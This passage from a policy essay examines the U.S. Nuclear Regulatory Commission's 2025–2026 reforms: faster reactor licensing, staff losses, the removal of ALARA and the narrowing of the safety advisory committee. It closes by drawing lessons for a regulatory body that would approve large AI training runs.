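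Trump's evidence was that between 1954 and 1978 the United States had authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete, while only two authorised since then had entered commercial operation. The NRC can't be responsible for all of that decline. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an article that favours the reforms, reports that the commission grew to about 4,000 employees by 2010 to handle a wave of applications, most of which came to nothing. Companies obtained licences for several plants and then decided the plants were too expensive to build.

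### Faster licences

Licensing has sped up. In September 2026 the commission approved construction of the country's first commercial small modular reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee, after a 14-month review. The approval came four months ahead of schedule and was the commission's second major reactor approval of the year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The Tennessee Valley Authority, which will own the reactor, still needs an operating licence. T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor* reports that the authority had not announced a construction date.

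It is hard to say which reform was responsible, because the mission, the deadlines, the leadership and the political pressure all changed within two years. Clinch River also had a head start, because the NRC had already approved its site in 2019.

More staff do not seem to be the explanation. The NRC lost a net 500 or so people between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026. The ADVANCE Act allowed the commission to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. In two years it gave 18 employees a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses, averaging about $18,600, and used neither of the other powers. It also did not set measures for judging whether the powers worked. The commission thus missed a chance to learn about incentives, since bonuses are one of the few tools here whose effect an agency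 could test on its own staff.

### Safety after the reforms

One of several complaints from critics of the reforms concerns ALARA, the principle that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the legal limits. It assumes that any dose, however small, adds proportionally to the risk of cancer, an assumption Trump's order calls unscientific. In March 2026 the NRC finished new licensing rules for advanced reactors and left the term out. It explained that its general radiation rules were enough, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). In July it proposed removing ALARA from its radiation protection rules as well.

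The commission is also weakening its second reviewer, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that has examined reactor safety since 1957. A rule published on 17 November 2026 will end the committee's regular role in licence renewals, its three-yearly review of the NRC's safety research, and its right to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The committee's chairman welcomed the change. But Bubb and Warren's moderate reviewer is most useful when a regulator has strong reasons to approve quickly.

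NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop. However, Freedom Bunker quotes GAO as reporting that most of the people GAO interviewed, inside and outside the agency, were not concerned about the NRC's ability to ensure safety. The chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the commission's autonomy. *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) reports his view that soaring demand for power requires regulators to license reactors more quickly.

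The accident record can't settle the argument for a very long time. Nobody has yet built the Clinch River reactor. Even for the existing fleet, showing with 95% confidence that severe accidents happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years would take 30,000 reactor-years without one. With a little over 90 reactors, that is more than three centuries. The NRC's incentives may now favor approval, because everyone can see right away when a permit arrives four months early, while evidence of a mistake would emerge very slowly.

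Other measurements could show trouble sooner. In September 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, two senior Democrats on the congressional spending committees, sent the NRC a letter with 17 requests (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They asked for ten years of data on workers' radiation exposure as a baseline, and for every formal objection by the agency's staff to the new rules. They also asked what results would cause the commission to restore a requirement it had removed.

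Legislators reforming a resumption body would have to ask for the same things before changing its incentives, because a baseline is hard to reconstruct afterwards. They would also have less time to use the answers. The NRC can reinstate a radiation limit after a few bad years, but a body that had become too willing to permit large training runs might get no such warning.
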